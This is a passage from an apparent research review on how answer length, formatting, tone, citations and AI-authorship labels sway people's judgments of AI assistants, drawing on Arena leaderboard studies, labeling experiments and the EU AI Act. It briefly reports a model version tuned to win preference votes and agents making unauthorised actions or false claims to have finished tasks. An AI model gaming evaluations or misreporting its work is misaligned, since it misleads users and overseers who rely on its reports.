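| Change in a hired worker's chance of finishing with a five-star rating, per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | none |

Prices on these jobs ran from $30 to $250, so employers had been willing to pay quite a lot for a tailored proposal. This was reasonable because workers who wrote better proposals were more likely to finish the job well. After ChatGPT's release, the proposals stopped predicting this, and employers paid less for them.

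The proposals' scores varied more after ChatGPT than before it, probably because some workers used AI and others did not. The time workers spent on an application still predicted a good result about as well as before, but employers cannot see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

On Freelancer.com, the cue kept varying after it stopped being informative. Such a cue can still affect people's choices until they notice that it is useless. The optimistic argument, by contrast, assumes that a cue loses its influence because it no longer varies.

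Employers did notice fairly quickly. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website around April 2023, when it gave paying members a tool that writes cover letters. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, starting in the first month. It weakened more among employers who had recently hired someone for similar work. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, which suggests that employers had begun to distrust tailored letters in general.

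Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores instead, and the link between those scores and replies grew by 22%. Reputation may be a poor replacement, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can see, including reputation, account for only about 3% of the differences in ability that the old proposals had signalled.

Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information, to see how losing that signal affects hiring. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is more extreme than the real market, where employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or completed jobs in the five months after the tool appeared. Their hiring result is compatible with the simulation, in which total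 hires fell by only 1.5%. But if much less able workers had been winning the jobs, completion should eventually have fallen, and five months may have been too short to show it.

Freelancer.com is the closest measured case of AI making a writing cue easy to produce, but the cue was not quite fluency. Before ChatGPT, employers would pay more for workers whose proposals engaged with the job, and Galdin and Silbert found no significant willingness to pay for the other qualities they scored, including clean English and a professional tone. Employers also learn whether the worker finished the job, while people who ask an assistant about history or health often don't find out whether the answer was right. In experiments by Jones's group, people without feedback did not learn to discount a bad adviser.

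### Length, formatting and tone

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, offers a good view of how people choose between fluent assistants. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models with a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength and turns the gap between two strengths into a chance of winning:

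P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the strengths a and b are equal, each model wins half the votes. If a is larger by 1, A wins 73% of them.

A model can earn a high strength through good answers or through answers that merely look good. To separate the two, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the answers to the formula. With one feature, such as length, it becomes:

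P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × z))

Here z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and g is a coefficient, estimated from the votes, that measures how strongly z affects the votes. A difference of 20 tokens gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. The strengths a and b then estimate how the models would do if their answers had the same length.

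In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, published rankings adjusted for answer length and the use of headings, bold text and lists. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Some of the small models' popularity had evidently come from the length and formatting of their answers.

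In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone, using another language model to classify tone. A positive coefficient means the feature helped an answer win.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.014 |
| Number of emoji | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
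| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |

Length affected people's preferences far more than anything else, about eight times as much as headings. The preference for length is harmful because longer explanations also make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is right.

The figures for tone are harder to interpret. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. In the post's examples, the "very negative" answer bluntly and correctly tells the user that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, while the "neutral" one fails at the simple task of writing a sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last. Voters who prefer the negative answer may be rewarding its content.

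The adjustment for length has the same problem, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge. An answer may be long because it works through the reasoning, in which case removing the advantage of length also removes some deserved credit. Randomly assigning people long and short versions of the same answer would separate the effect of length from that of the reasoning, but the leaderboard data are only observations of how people voted.

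Developers can optimise models for these votes. In 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. The site's managers complained that Meta should have made clear the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). That version fell in the ranking when the site adjusted for style and tone.

Human advisers in Radzevick and Moore's experiments overstated their certainty more when they had rivals. Assistants that compete for votes could become more assertive in the same way. A ranking that adjusts only for length, formatting, emoji and tone would reward them for it, because those features do not capture how certain an answer sounds.

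### Citations that do not support the claim

Assistants that search the web can also differ in how many sources they cite. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 search-enabled models over seven weeks. Voters favored longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209).

The researchers then tested whether the citations had to be relevant. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model split each answer into separate claims, read the web page cited for each claim, and decide whether the page supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so an irrelevant citation was associated with nearly as large an advantage. Citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference. Some of the irrelevant pages were about a related subject,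 and in other cases the claim went slightly further than the source.

If voters had opened the links and cared about what they found, irrelevant citations should have lost an answer votes, so most voters probably judged by whether an answer had links. But Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis shows only correlations. Answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of every kind, and voters may have liked them for being thorough. Votes also express preference, and a person can like having ten links to explore without believing the answer more.

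Voters may want to see some sources but not care how many. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that citation count no longer had a significant effect when the analysis included only conversations in which both answers cited at least one news source. The quality ratings and political leanings of the news outlets had no significant effect either, but longer answers still did better. The restriction also left fewer votes, which makes any effect harder to detect.

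People who know a subject well seem to be less swayed by an answer's length. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar comparison in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions, the coefficient for length was 0.141, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena. The researchers also clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers who could open the cited sources. They controlled for length and for how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Length had no significant effect. Another set of 169 comparisons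 by doctoral-level judges showed the same pattern for citations.

These results suggest that the appeal of irrelevant links depends on the reader. However, readers' expertise may not explain the whole difference, because scientific questions differ from the requests on a public website and the two models in each *SciArena* comparison worked from the same documents.

Developers often use language models as judges in place of people. When Hou and colleagues gave four models pairs of answers that researchers had already judged, all four favoured a wider range of sources more strongly than the researchers had, even though the models could not open any of the sources. The same difference in range raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with the researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models. Two of the models, Gemma and Qwen, also strongly favoured longer answers. A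 developer who trains an assistant on such judgments may teach it to cite varied sources whether or not they support its claims.

### What leaderboards correct for now

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment for style. Since August 2025 it has shown the unadjusted search ranking by default because style seemed to affect votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that adjusts for answers' length, formatting and loading time.

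In May 2026 Arena began to correct for two more biases, both seen in votes from ordinary chats where the site had unexpectedly offered users two answers to choose from. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. They may have grown used to that company's style, but a new model from the same company may also continue the conversation better.

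Adjusting for style does not make voters better at noticing errors. Suppose two equally long and tidy answers give the boiling point of water on the summit of Everest, one as 85 °C and the other as 70 °C. A voter who cannot tell which is right may choose either, and the adjusted ranking will count the vote the same way the unadjusted one does.

Arena has therefore also started to rank models by what happens when they carry out tasks. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the files a model produces, ask it to try again or express disapproval. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished. A computer command either works or fails, however well the model describes it. But users can only express disapproval if they notice that something is wrong, and some of the early measures had obvious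 faults. One counted only how often a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit until Arena changed the measure in September.

Other doubts concern how companies use the rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested models privately on the site and published only some of the scores. If a company tries ten equally good versions and publishes only the best score, luck alone will raise that score by about one and a half times its usual random error. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the site's April 2026 rules, which still let companies test several unreleased versions and receive the conversations from those tests. The site marks a new model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. These new votes remove the effect of luck but not the effect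 of adapting a model to voters' tastes.

### How much accuracy users can detect

A small calculation shows what equal style can and cannot do for accuracy. Suppose assistant A is right 90% of the time and assistant B 80%. Each user chooses the one that seems more useful, with some random variation, according to:

usefulness = 2 × style + 10 × d × accuracy

Style is a score from 0 to 1, and d is the share of accuracy that users can detect (unrelated to the d' of signal detection theory). The Bradley-Terry formula, with usefulness in place of strength, gives the share of users who pick A.

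| Style | Share of accuracy users detect (d) | A's lead in usefulness | Users who pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ahead by 0.5 | 0.2 | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 | 31% |
| Equal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| B ahead by 0.5 | 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 50% |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 73% |

The weights 2 and 10 are invented, so only the pattern is informative. As the optimist argues, equal style helps the more accurate assistant, taking it from a clear loss to a narrow win. But A makes half as many errors as B and still attracts only 55% of users, because they can detect so little of the difference. At that level of detection, a lead of 0.1 in style would let B attract as many users as A. That lead could come from length, a display of citations or a more confident tone.

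Accuracy also becomes harder to compete on as assistants improve. If A is right 98% of the time, B is right 97% of the time, and their style is the same, A attracts 50.5% of users when d is 0.2 and only 52.5% when users detect every error. Yet B makes 1.5 times as many errors as A, which could matter a lot to someone who asks about drug doses.

The optimist's claim that users want correct answers applies mainly to questions that have correct answers. In *Search Arena*, only 19.3% of requests simply asked for a fact. Others asked for recommendations, analysis or creative writing, where a reader can reasonably prefer the more pleasant text. Length also mattered less than half as much for factual requests (0.156) as overall, which suggests that long answers impress people less when they want a particular fact.

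Even users who check every answer may need a long time to find the better assistant. Suppose someone asks assistant A, which is right 90% of the time, and assistant B, which is right 80% of the time, ten questions each and marks every answer correctly. A will come out ahead about 62% of the time, B will come out ahead about 16% of the time, and they will tie about 21% of the time. Most people check far fewer answers and make mistakes when they check.

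Companies and software developers are in a better position to compare accuracy. A firm that wants an assistant for customer service can run 500 past questions with known answers through both models. The ten-point gap would then be more than four times as large as the usual random error, so the firm would almost certainly choose A, even if B wrote more attractively. Testing therefore brings d close to 1 for whatever the test covers. The optimistic argument depends heavily on how many firms choose models this way, which votes on a public website don't measure. A firm that picks the top model on a preference ranking without testing it relies on the voters' ability to detect differences in accuracy.

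People's votes can also determine which assistant others get. Arena's model router, Max, picks a model for each request, drawing on more than five million of the site's votes. In May 2026, Arena announced that Max would become the default for direct chats on the site (*Multimodal Max*, 2026). Users who keep the default don't compare the assistants themselves, so if voters preferred long answers or many citations, that preference may shape the answers these users receive.

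### Choosing an assistant and trusting AI

Equal fluency cancels out only when users are choosing between assistants. They can also look something up on a website, ask a friend or leave the question unanswered. Suppose that this third option has a fixed usefulness of 1.5 and that users can detect a fifth of the assistants' accuracy. If both assistants write badly, with a style score of 0, 71% of users choose one of them, compared with 95% if both write perfectly, with a score of 1. In both cases, 55% of those who choose an assistant choose A. Better writing by both assistants therefore draws many more people to AI without changing the split between the assistants or making either one more accurate.

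The example is about people's choices, and the same can happen with belief. If several assistants wrote fabrications as fluent as those that misled readers in Zhang and colleagues' study, fluency would give none of them an advantage, but readers might still believe all of them too readily.

Competition also shows users only which assistant is more accurate, not how accurate each one is. Users might correctly decide that A is more accurate than B but believe that A is right 99% of the time when the true figure is 90%, and so check its answers too seldom. The freelance market avoided part of this problem because employers came to doubt tailored letters in general.

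Competition on accuracy would still help in another way. If it raised A's accuracy from 90% to 98%, a user who already believed that A was right 99% of the time would be nearly correct without having learned anything. The remaining errors would do less harm on average, but a user who had stopped checking would be unlikely to catch them.

Having several equally fluent assistants can also help users find errors, but only if they ask more than one. Suppose A and B answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 26% of questions, and each disagreement shows that one of the answers is wrong. A is right in only 69% of those cases, so even someone who trusted A completely would have a good reason to look further. Real assistants share many of their errors, which would make disagreements rarer and leave some mistakes undetected.

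## Disclosed AI authorship and judged accuracy

After AI made tailored letters easy to write, employers on Freelancer.com began to doubt them on their own. Most readers don't have that experience, so lawmakers have tried telling people when an AI wrote what they are reading. A source label is a notice of whether an AI, a person or both wrote a text.

A label disclosing AI authorship might change a text's judged accuracy, readers' trust in its source, its persuasiveness, and readers' willingness to share it. Researchers measure persuasion by how much opinions move after reading, and sharing usually by how likely people say they are to pass the text on. A text can score higher on one of these outcomes and lower on another. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed Americans a mixture of true and false news headlines. Participants rated the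 true ones 1.32 points higher for accuracy on a six-point scale, but they were slightly more willing to share the false ones.

### Doubting right and wrong answers alike

The invented readers from the earlier example accept 70 of 100 correct answers and 40 of 100 wrong ones in plain wording. Suppose an AI label makes them more sceptical of every answer, so that an answer has to feel 0.3 standard deviations more correct before they accept it. They now accept 59 of the correct answers and 29 of the wrong ones. Their acceptance bias (c) rises from −0.14 to +0.16, meaning they reject more answers, but their discrimination (d') is still 0.78, meaning they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

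Whether the label helps depends on how often the answers are wrong. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the label leads these readers to reject about 100 more correct answers and 11 more wrong ones. At that error rate, it does more harm than good unless accepting a wrong answer is at least nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

An AI label could help people tell true claims from false ones if it prompted them to read more carefully or look things up. It could also help people who read both AI and human texts if the AI texts were wrong more often, because the label would then indicate lower accuracy. Altay and Gilardi ruled out this second possibility by making half of the AI headlines and half of the human headlines true.

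### A small penalty for news

Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 participants in total. In the first, run in 2023, American participants each saw 16 headlines that looked like Facebook posts. The true ones came from mainstream news outlets and the false ones from fact-checking websites. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote another version of each headline from the full article, and participants saw either that version or the original. Some participants saw no labels, and others saw some headlines labeled "Generated by Artificial Intelligence".

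The "AI-generated" label lowered the judged accuracy of AI-written headlines by 0.21 points, with about the same drop for true and false headlines. The researchers also put the label on some human-written headlines, whose combined ratings for accuracy and sharing fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points. The drop therefore came from the label, not the text. It was small, about a sixth of the gap between true and false headlines. A label that called a headline false lowered its judged accuracy by 0.58 points, so participants did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false".

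Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals. The label roughly cancelled this advantage. Smoother wording may have inflated the ratings of ChatGPT's headlines somewhat, but ChatGPT wrote them from the articles instead of rewording the originals, so it may also have chosen more convincing facts.

These participants were volunteers from a website that pays people to take part in research, and such people may know more about AI than most. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, instead surveyed 3,861 British adults from a panel that recruits people by drawing addresses at random. In mid-2024, each participant read an article about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) on a page that resembled the BBC News website. For half of them, the article ended with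 an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

The AI label lowered judged accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy, but did not change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation online. Everyone read about the same policy and the study included no false version, so the results cannot show whether the label affected how well people told true information from false.

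Wang and colleagues also had half of the participants first read a short, neutral account of generative AI and its use in news. They expected this to increase the label's penalty, but the penalty was 0.16 points smaller in this group. By a rough calculation, it was 0.08 points for those who read the account and 0.24 for those who did not. The researchers suggest that the account made AI writing seem more normal. If so, the penalty may shrink as people get used to AI writing.

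### No penalty for policy arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found no such penalty. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or importing medicines. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected their factual errors. They told some participants that the author was "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

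The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Although 94.6% of the participants who saw the AI label believed it, their support moved about as much as that of participants who saw no label (the difference was 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96). Judged accuracy and willingness to share also did not differ significantly between any of the three groups.

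The finding on persuasion is fairly strong, because the interval makes it unlikely that a label removes much of the 9.74-point effect. The finding on judged accuracy is weaker. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a three-point difference in support, which they measured before and after the message. Participants could rate the message's accuracy only after reading it, and a small difference is harder to detect without an earlier rating. The penalties in the news experiments were 2% to 4% of the rating scale, so Gallegos and colleagues could have missed one of that size.

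Some results also suggest a small preference for the human expert. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed their label, the human label moved support 1.82 points more than the AI label, a difference close to statistical significance (p = 0.063). Among older participants, the difference was 3.13 points and significant. But labelling laws generally leave human writing unlabelled, so the comparison with unlabelled text is more relevant to them.

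### Labels and faulty arguments

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether source labels affect how well people judge reasoning. Each of their 505 American participants read 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a sweeping conclusion from a few cases or a claim that a practice must be good because it is traditional. Participants first read a short introduction to fallacies, then rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5. Each participant saw either the same source label on every comment or no labels. Whatever the label, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

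| Label | Judged logical accuracy of comments with a fallacy | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Ratings of the sound comments averaged 3.84 and were similar under every label, so the gap between sound and faulty comments was about 1.4 points without a label and about 0.5 points with the human label. The human label seems to have made participants worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, rather than more willing to accept arguments in general, because it raised the ratings of bad arguments but not of good ones. Participants who saw either of the labels that put the human first finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28. They may have read less critically, as Hosking's raters seem to have done with assertive answers.

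Readers who saw no label judged the comments about as strictly as readers who believed an AI had written them. The human label had a surprisingly large effect, raising the ratings of faulty comments by nearly a full point, about six times the penalty in the British survey, which used a scale of the same length. The size of this effect needs replication because it is so far from the other results. Participants also judged reasoning rather than facts, and a reader can spot a faulty inference without knowing the subject.

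### Why the results differ

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The British survey and the American experiment on policy messages both found that an AI label did not change support for a policy. One found that the label slightly lowered judged accuracy, while the other found no such effect but may have missed a small one.

The kind of text may explain part of the difference. A news headline gives readers nothing to check, so they have to rely on the writer to have found out what happened. An argument for a policy contains its own reasons, which readers can weigh whoever wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that messages built on evidence and logic may resist the effect of a label. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a related result for texts that correct health misinformation, in which an "AI-written" label made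 the texts less persuasive but strong arguments partly made up for it.

The AI label may lower judged accuracy more when readers can compare labelled and unlabelled items. Altay and Gilardi report that in an earlier study by Longoni and colleagues, the AI label lowered the judged accuracy of human-written headlines by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw only one kind of label and by 3.63 points when they saw both AI and human labels. But the penalty doesn't require a comparison, because it also appeared in the British survey, where participants read a single article.

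The labels also differed in wording. "An expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" presents the model as an expert, which may have cancelled any distrust of AI. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of "expert" from that of "AI". "ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" includes no such praise and names a product that some readers may dislike. Readers trusted the better medical answers less when they were labeled "AI" or "doctor assisted by AI" than when they were labeled "doctor", though the evidence was weak.

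The best-tested explanation is what readers take "AI-generated" to mean. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave some of 3,003 American and British participants a definition of the label before they rated ten headlines. The definitions varied in how much the AI had done:

| What participants learned "AI-generated" meant | Effect of the label on ratings, compared with no label |
|---|---|
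| No definition | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | Not significant |
| A journalist chose the topic and sources and AI wrote a first draft | Not significant |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

The ratings here combine accuracy and sharing on the six-point scale. People given no definition of the label reacted like those told that AI had done everything, and when asked what the label meant, participants agreed most with "AI wrote the whole article". The penalty therefore comes partly from readers' guess that human supervision was missing. Participants in the fallacy experiment made similar inferences from mixed labels, taking "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas with AI polish and "AI with human assistance" to mean the AI's ideas with a person's corrections.

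The effect of a label also depends on what readers assume without one. In the policy experiment, 31% of participants who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. If everyone who thinks an AI wrote a text rates it three points lower, a label that raises the share who think so from 31% to 95% will lower the average rating by only about 1.9 points. As more readers assume that any unlabelled text may come from a machine, AI labels should have less effect and human labels more. This fits the results of the fallacy experiment in January 2026, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show a trend.

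### Text without a label

Labelling some items may affect how people judge the rest. In the implied truth effect, labelling some false news as false makes people believe the unlabelled false news more. The usual explanation is that readers assume unlabelled items have passed a fact check (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*).

Part of this inference is reasonable. Suppose 28% of the headlines on a website are false and fact-checkers label half of these. Only about 16% of the unlabelled headlines are then false, so a reader is right to trust them a little more. But the reader will also wrongly trust the false headlines that the checkers missed a little more.

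AI labels justify a much smaller increase in trust in unlabelled headlines. Suppose AI wrote 20% of the headlines, and 40% of the AI headlines and 25% of the human ones are false. Overall, 28% are again false. If the website labels all the AI headlines, 25% of the unlabelled ones are false, barely below the overall rate. A reader who takes a missing AI label as a sign of truth therefore makes a larger error than one who does the same with a missing "false" label.

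Altay and Gilardi looked for this effect in both experiments and did not find it. In the second, unlabelled headlines gained a non-significant 0.04 points when labelled ones appeared among them. They also found no fall in trust in the news.

Results for images are less reassuring. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with either AI-generated or human-made images. As intended, labels on the AI images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled images. Participants seem to have relied on the label instead of judging the claim.

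Labels may affect judgments of pictures and text differently because readers often treat a photograph as evidence that something happened. Learning that an AI made the picture removes that evidence, while learning that a camera took it seems to add some. A sentence is not evidence of its own truth, so a label on text has less evidence to remove. Still, a claim can be true or false whether it is illustrated with a photograph or an AI image.

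### The reader who already knows

Someone who asks ChatGPT a question knows that an AI will answer. The experiments on headlines, articles and comments don't cover this case, because a label that tells readers what they already know gives them no new reason to doubt the text. A user who believes that an assistant is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80% will still believe this after reading "You are talking to an AI". That user needs to know how often the assistant is right about this kind of question.

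In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who knew they were consulting an AI about films still mostly accepted its wrong answers. Colombatto and Fleming found that calling an adviser an "algorithm" may make it more influential for some tasks.

Some researchers have hidden the identity of a conversation partner from participants. Gallegos and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI persuaded people in conversation about equally well however it was labeled. The health review describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and it fell further when they thought they were talking to a person. The evidence is therefore mixed. It also comes from people whom researchers could mislead about their partner, which is hard to do with someone who has opened a chatbot.

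A notice might still remind users of something they know but have stopped thinking about. The British survey is weak evidence against this, because reading about generative AI beforehand did not by itself change the judged accuracy of the article. That text was about AI in general, though, and a reminder beside a particular medical answer might have more effect. If the reminder only made users doubt every answer more, it would be the kind of label that makes them give up 100 right answers to avoid 11 wrong ones.

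Labels are more useful to people who read a chatbot's answer secondhand. People copy these answers into emails, forums and homework, where the reader may not know that an AI wrote them. Such readers are in the same position as the participants in the experiments, so a label could slightly lower how accurate they judge the text to be.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets out the Act's labelling duties. It has applied since 2 August 2026, although an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The table shows the duties that concern text, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

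| Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exception | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and other AI systems that interact directly with people | Tell people, from the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI | It is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated | The system only helps with standard editing | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
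| Businesses, public bodies and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Label the text clearly | A person has reviewed the substance, or an editor has control of it, and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it | 2 August 2026 |

Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a man who emails his sister a chatbot's advice about her rash does not have to say where it came from. Most of the chatbot's output will contain a machine-readable mark, but his sister will not see it unless her software displays it.

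In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) states that telling people they are using a chatbot should help them avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. It interprets the exception for obvious cases as covering only those that leave "almost no doubt" in the average user's mind. The Commission says that one prominent notice will usually be enough, but that periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where the risk of misleading people is higher, as with health, legal or financial advice. It also warns that people may stop noticing repeated notices, which it calls "banner blindness".

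The evidence gives little reason to expect that a notice of AI authorship will calibrate trust, so that people trust an assistant about as much as its accuracy deserves. Readers learn very little about an assistant's accuracy from the fact that it is an AI. After reading the same notice, someone might trust a good medical assistant too little and a bad one too much.

China's rules go further in one respect, because they cover both AI providers and the platforms where people share content, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues note. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies published the rules in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. In the United States, members of Congress introduced an AI Labeling Act and an AI Disclosure Act in 2023, but neither became law before that Congress ended.

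The European exemption for reviewed text may change what a label tells readers. Altay and Gilardi call it unrealistic to assume that an AI-generated headline had no human supervision, because major news organisations mostly use AI under journalists' supervision. Under Article 50, however, publishers must label public-interest text only if nobody has properly reviewed it, and a spelling check does not count as review. If publishers apply the rule as written, the label will mark texts that no person has properly checked, and readers who assume full automation will be roughly right. Doubting those texts more would then help readers tell accurate texts from inaccurate ones, provided that unreviewed texts contain more errors. But publishers may also label reviewed text to be safe, which would make the label a weaker cue.

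## Ways to keep style out of accuracy judgments

Labeling a text as AI-written does not show readers which of its claims are wrong. Other remedies try to do that, or at least to keep readers from trusting a confident tone instead of checking. They change how raters work, change the wording of the answer, or add information to the screen. A remedy is much more useful if it makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) than if it only makes them accept more or fewer answers of both kinds (acceptance bias).

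### Checking answers claim by claim

A rater who gives a whole answer one score can let its tone decide that score. Claim-level rating makes this harder. The rater splits the answer into separate factual claims, looks for evidence about each one, and marks it as supported, contradicted or undecided. For example, "Water boils at 85 °C on the summit of Mount Everest. There is no doubt about the figure" contains one claim to check, the temperature, and the second sentence doesn't count toward the rating.

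Checking individual claims is expensive. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports a cost of about $7.50 per claim for a set of 1,913 claims from AI answers, so checking an answer that makes ten claims would cost about $75. When two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. That figure overstates how well annotators agree, because the new annotators were given the passages behind the original verdicts and did not have to find the evidence themselves. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students who independently labelled 200 claims agreed on only 73%.

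Checking facts with software is much cheaper than having people do it. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that an automatic checker called SAFE took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer, and matched 84% of people's verdicts on the facts in a set of biographies. The paper's own checker, BAFE, matched 89% of them with a single web search per fact.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked 475 online workers with web access to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, but on the 280 sentences where it was least sure, it was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the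 AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then compared several kinds of help on the 280 hard sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict mostly made raters trust it more. They were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, up from 71.3% without help, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Seeing only the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted made them better judges. Their accuracy rose to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

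In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time, quoted evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues attribute the raters' improvement to practice, but in the later round they also averaged 13 sentences an hour instead of 25, so part of the improvement may have come from taking more time.

None of these studies varied the tone of the answers, and raters could usually still see the original wording. The studies show that checking claims against evidence can be fairly accurate, but they do not show how much this checking reduces the advantage of assertive wording.

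### Expert raters and clearer instructions

Experts can notice errors that crowd workers miss, as Hosking's group did in its study, but experts' time is scarce. Crowd workers can also give higher ratings than experts on questions other than accuracy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), their average ratings were higher on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, and their median agreement with the experts was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

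Screening crowd workers with a test does not ensure accurate judgments. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a review of 108 passages that people had marked as faulty. Many of these people were crowd workers who had passed such a test, yet the reviewers judged only 45.3% of the markings correct. Marking the exact words that are wrong is hard, and the reviewers' judgments may also have been disputable.

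Another approach is to tell raters how much weight to give style. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) instructs raters to call an entirely correct answer "much better" than one with a major mistake, and to use clarity and formatting to choose between two correct answers. But it also lists major differences in readability and formatting as grounds for "much better", so raters must decide for themselves what to do when the more readable answer is wrong. An instruction to put correctness first also can't help a rater who has not noticed the mistake.

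### Rewriting competing answers into one style

If raters cannot ignore style, a developer can try to remove the style differences between answers. A third model rewrites both answers in the same style, and the judge compares the rewritten versions. This takes only one extra model request per answer. The style adjustment on leaderboards instead corrects the votes afterwards.
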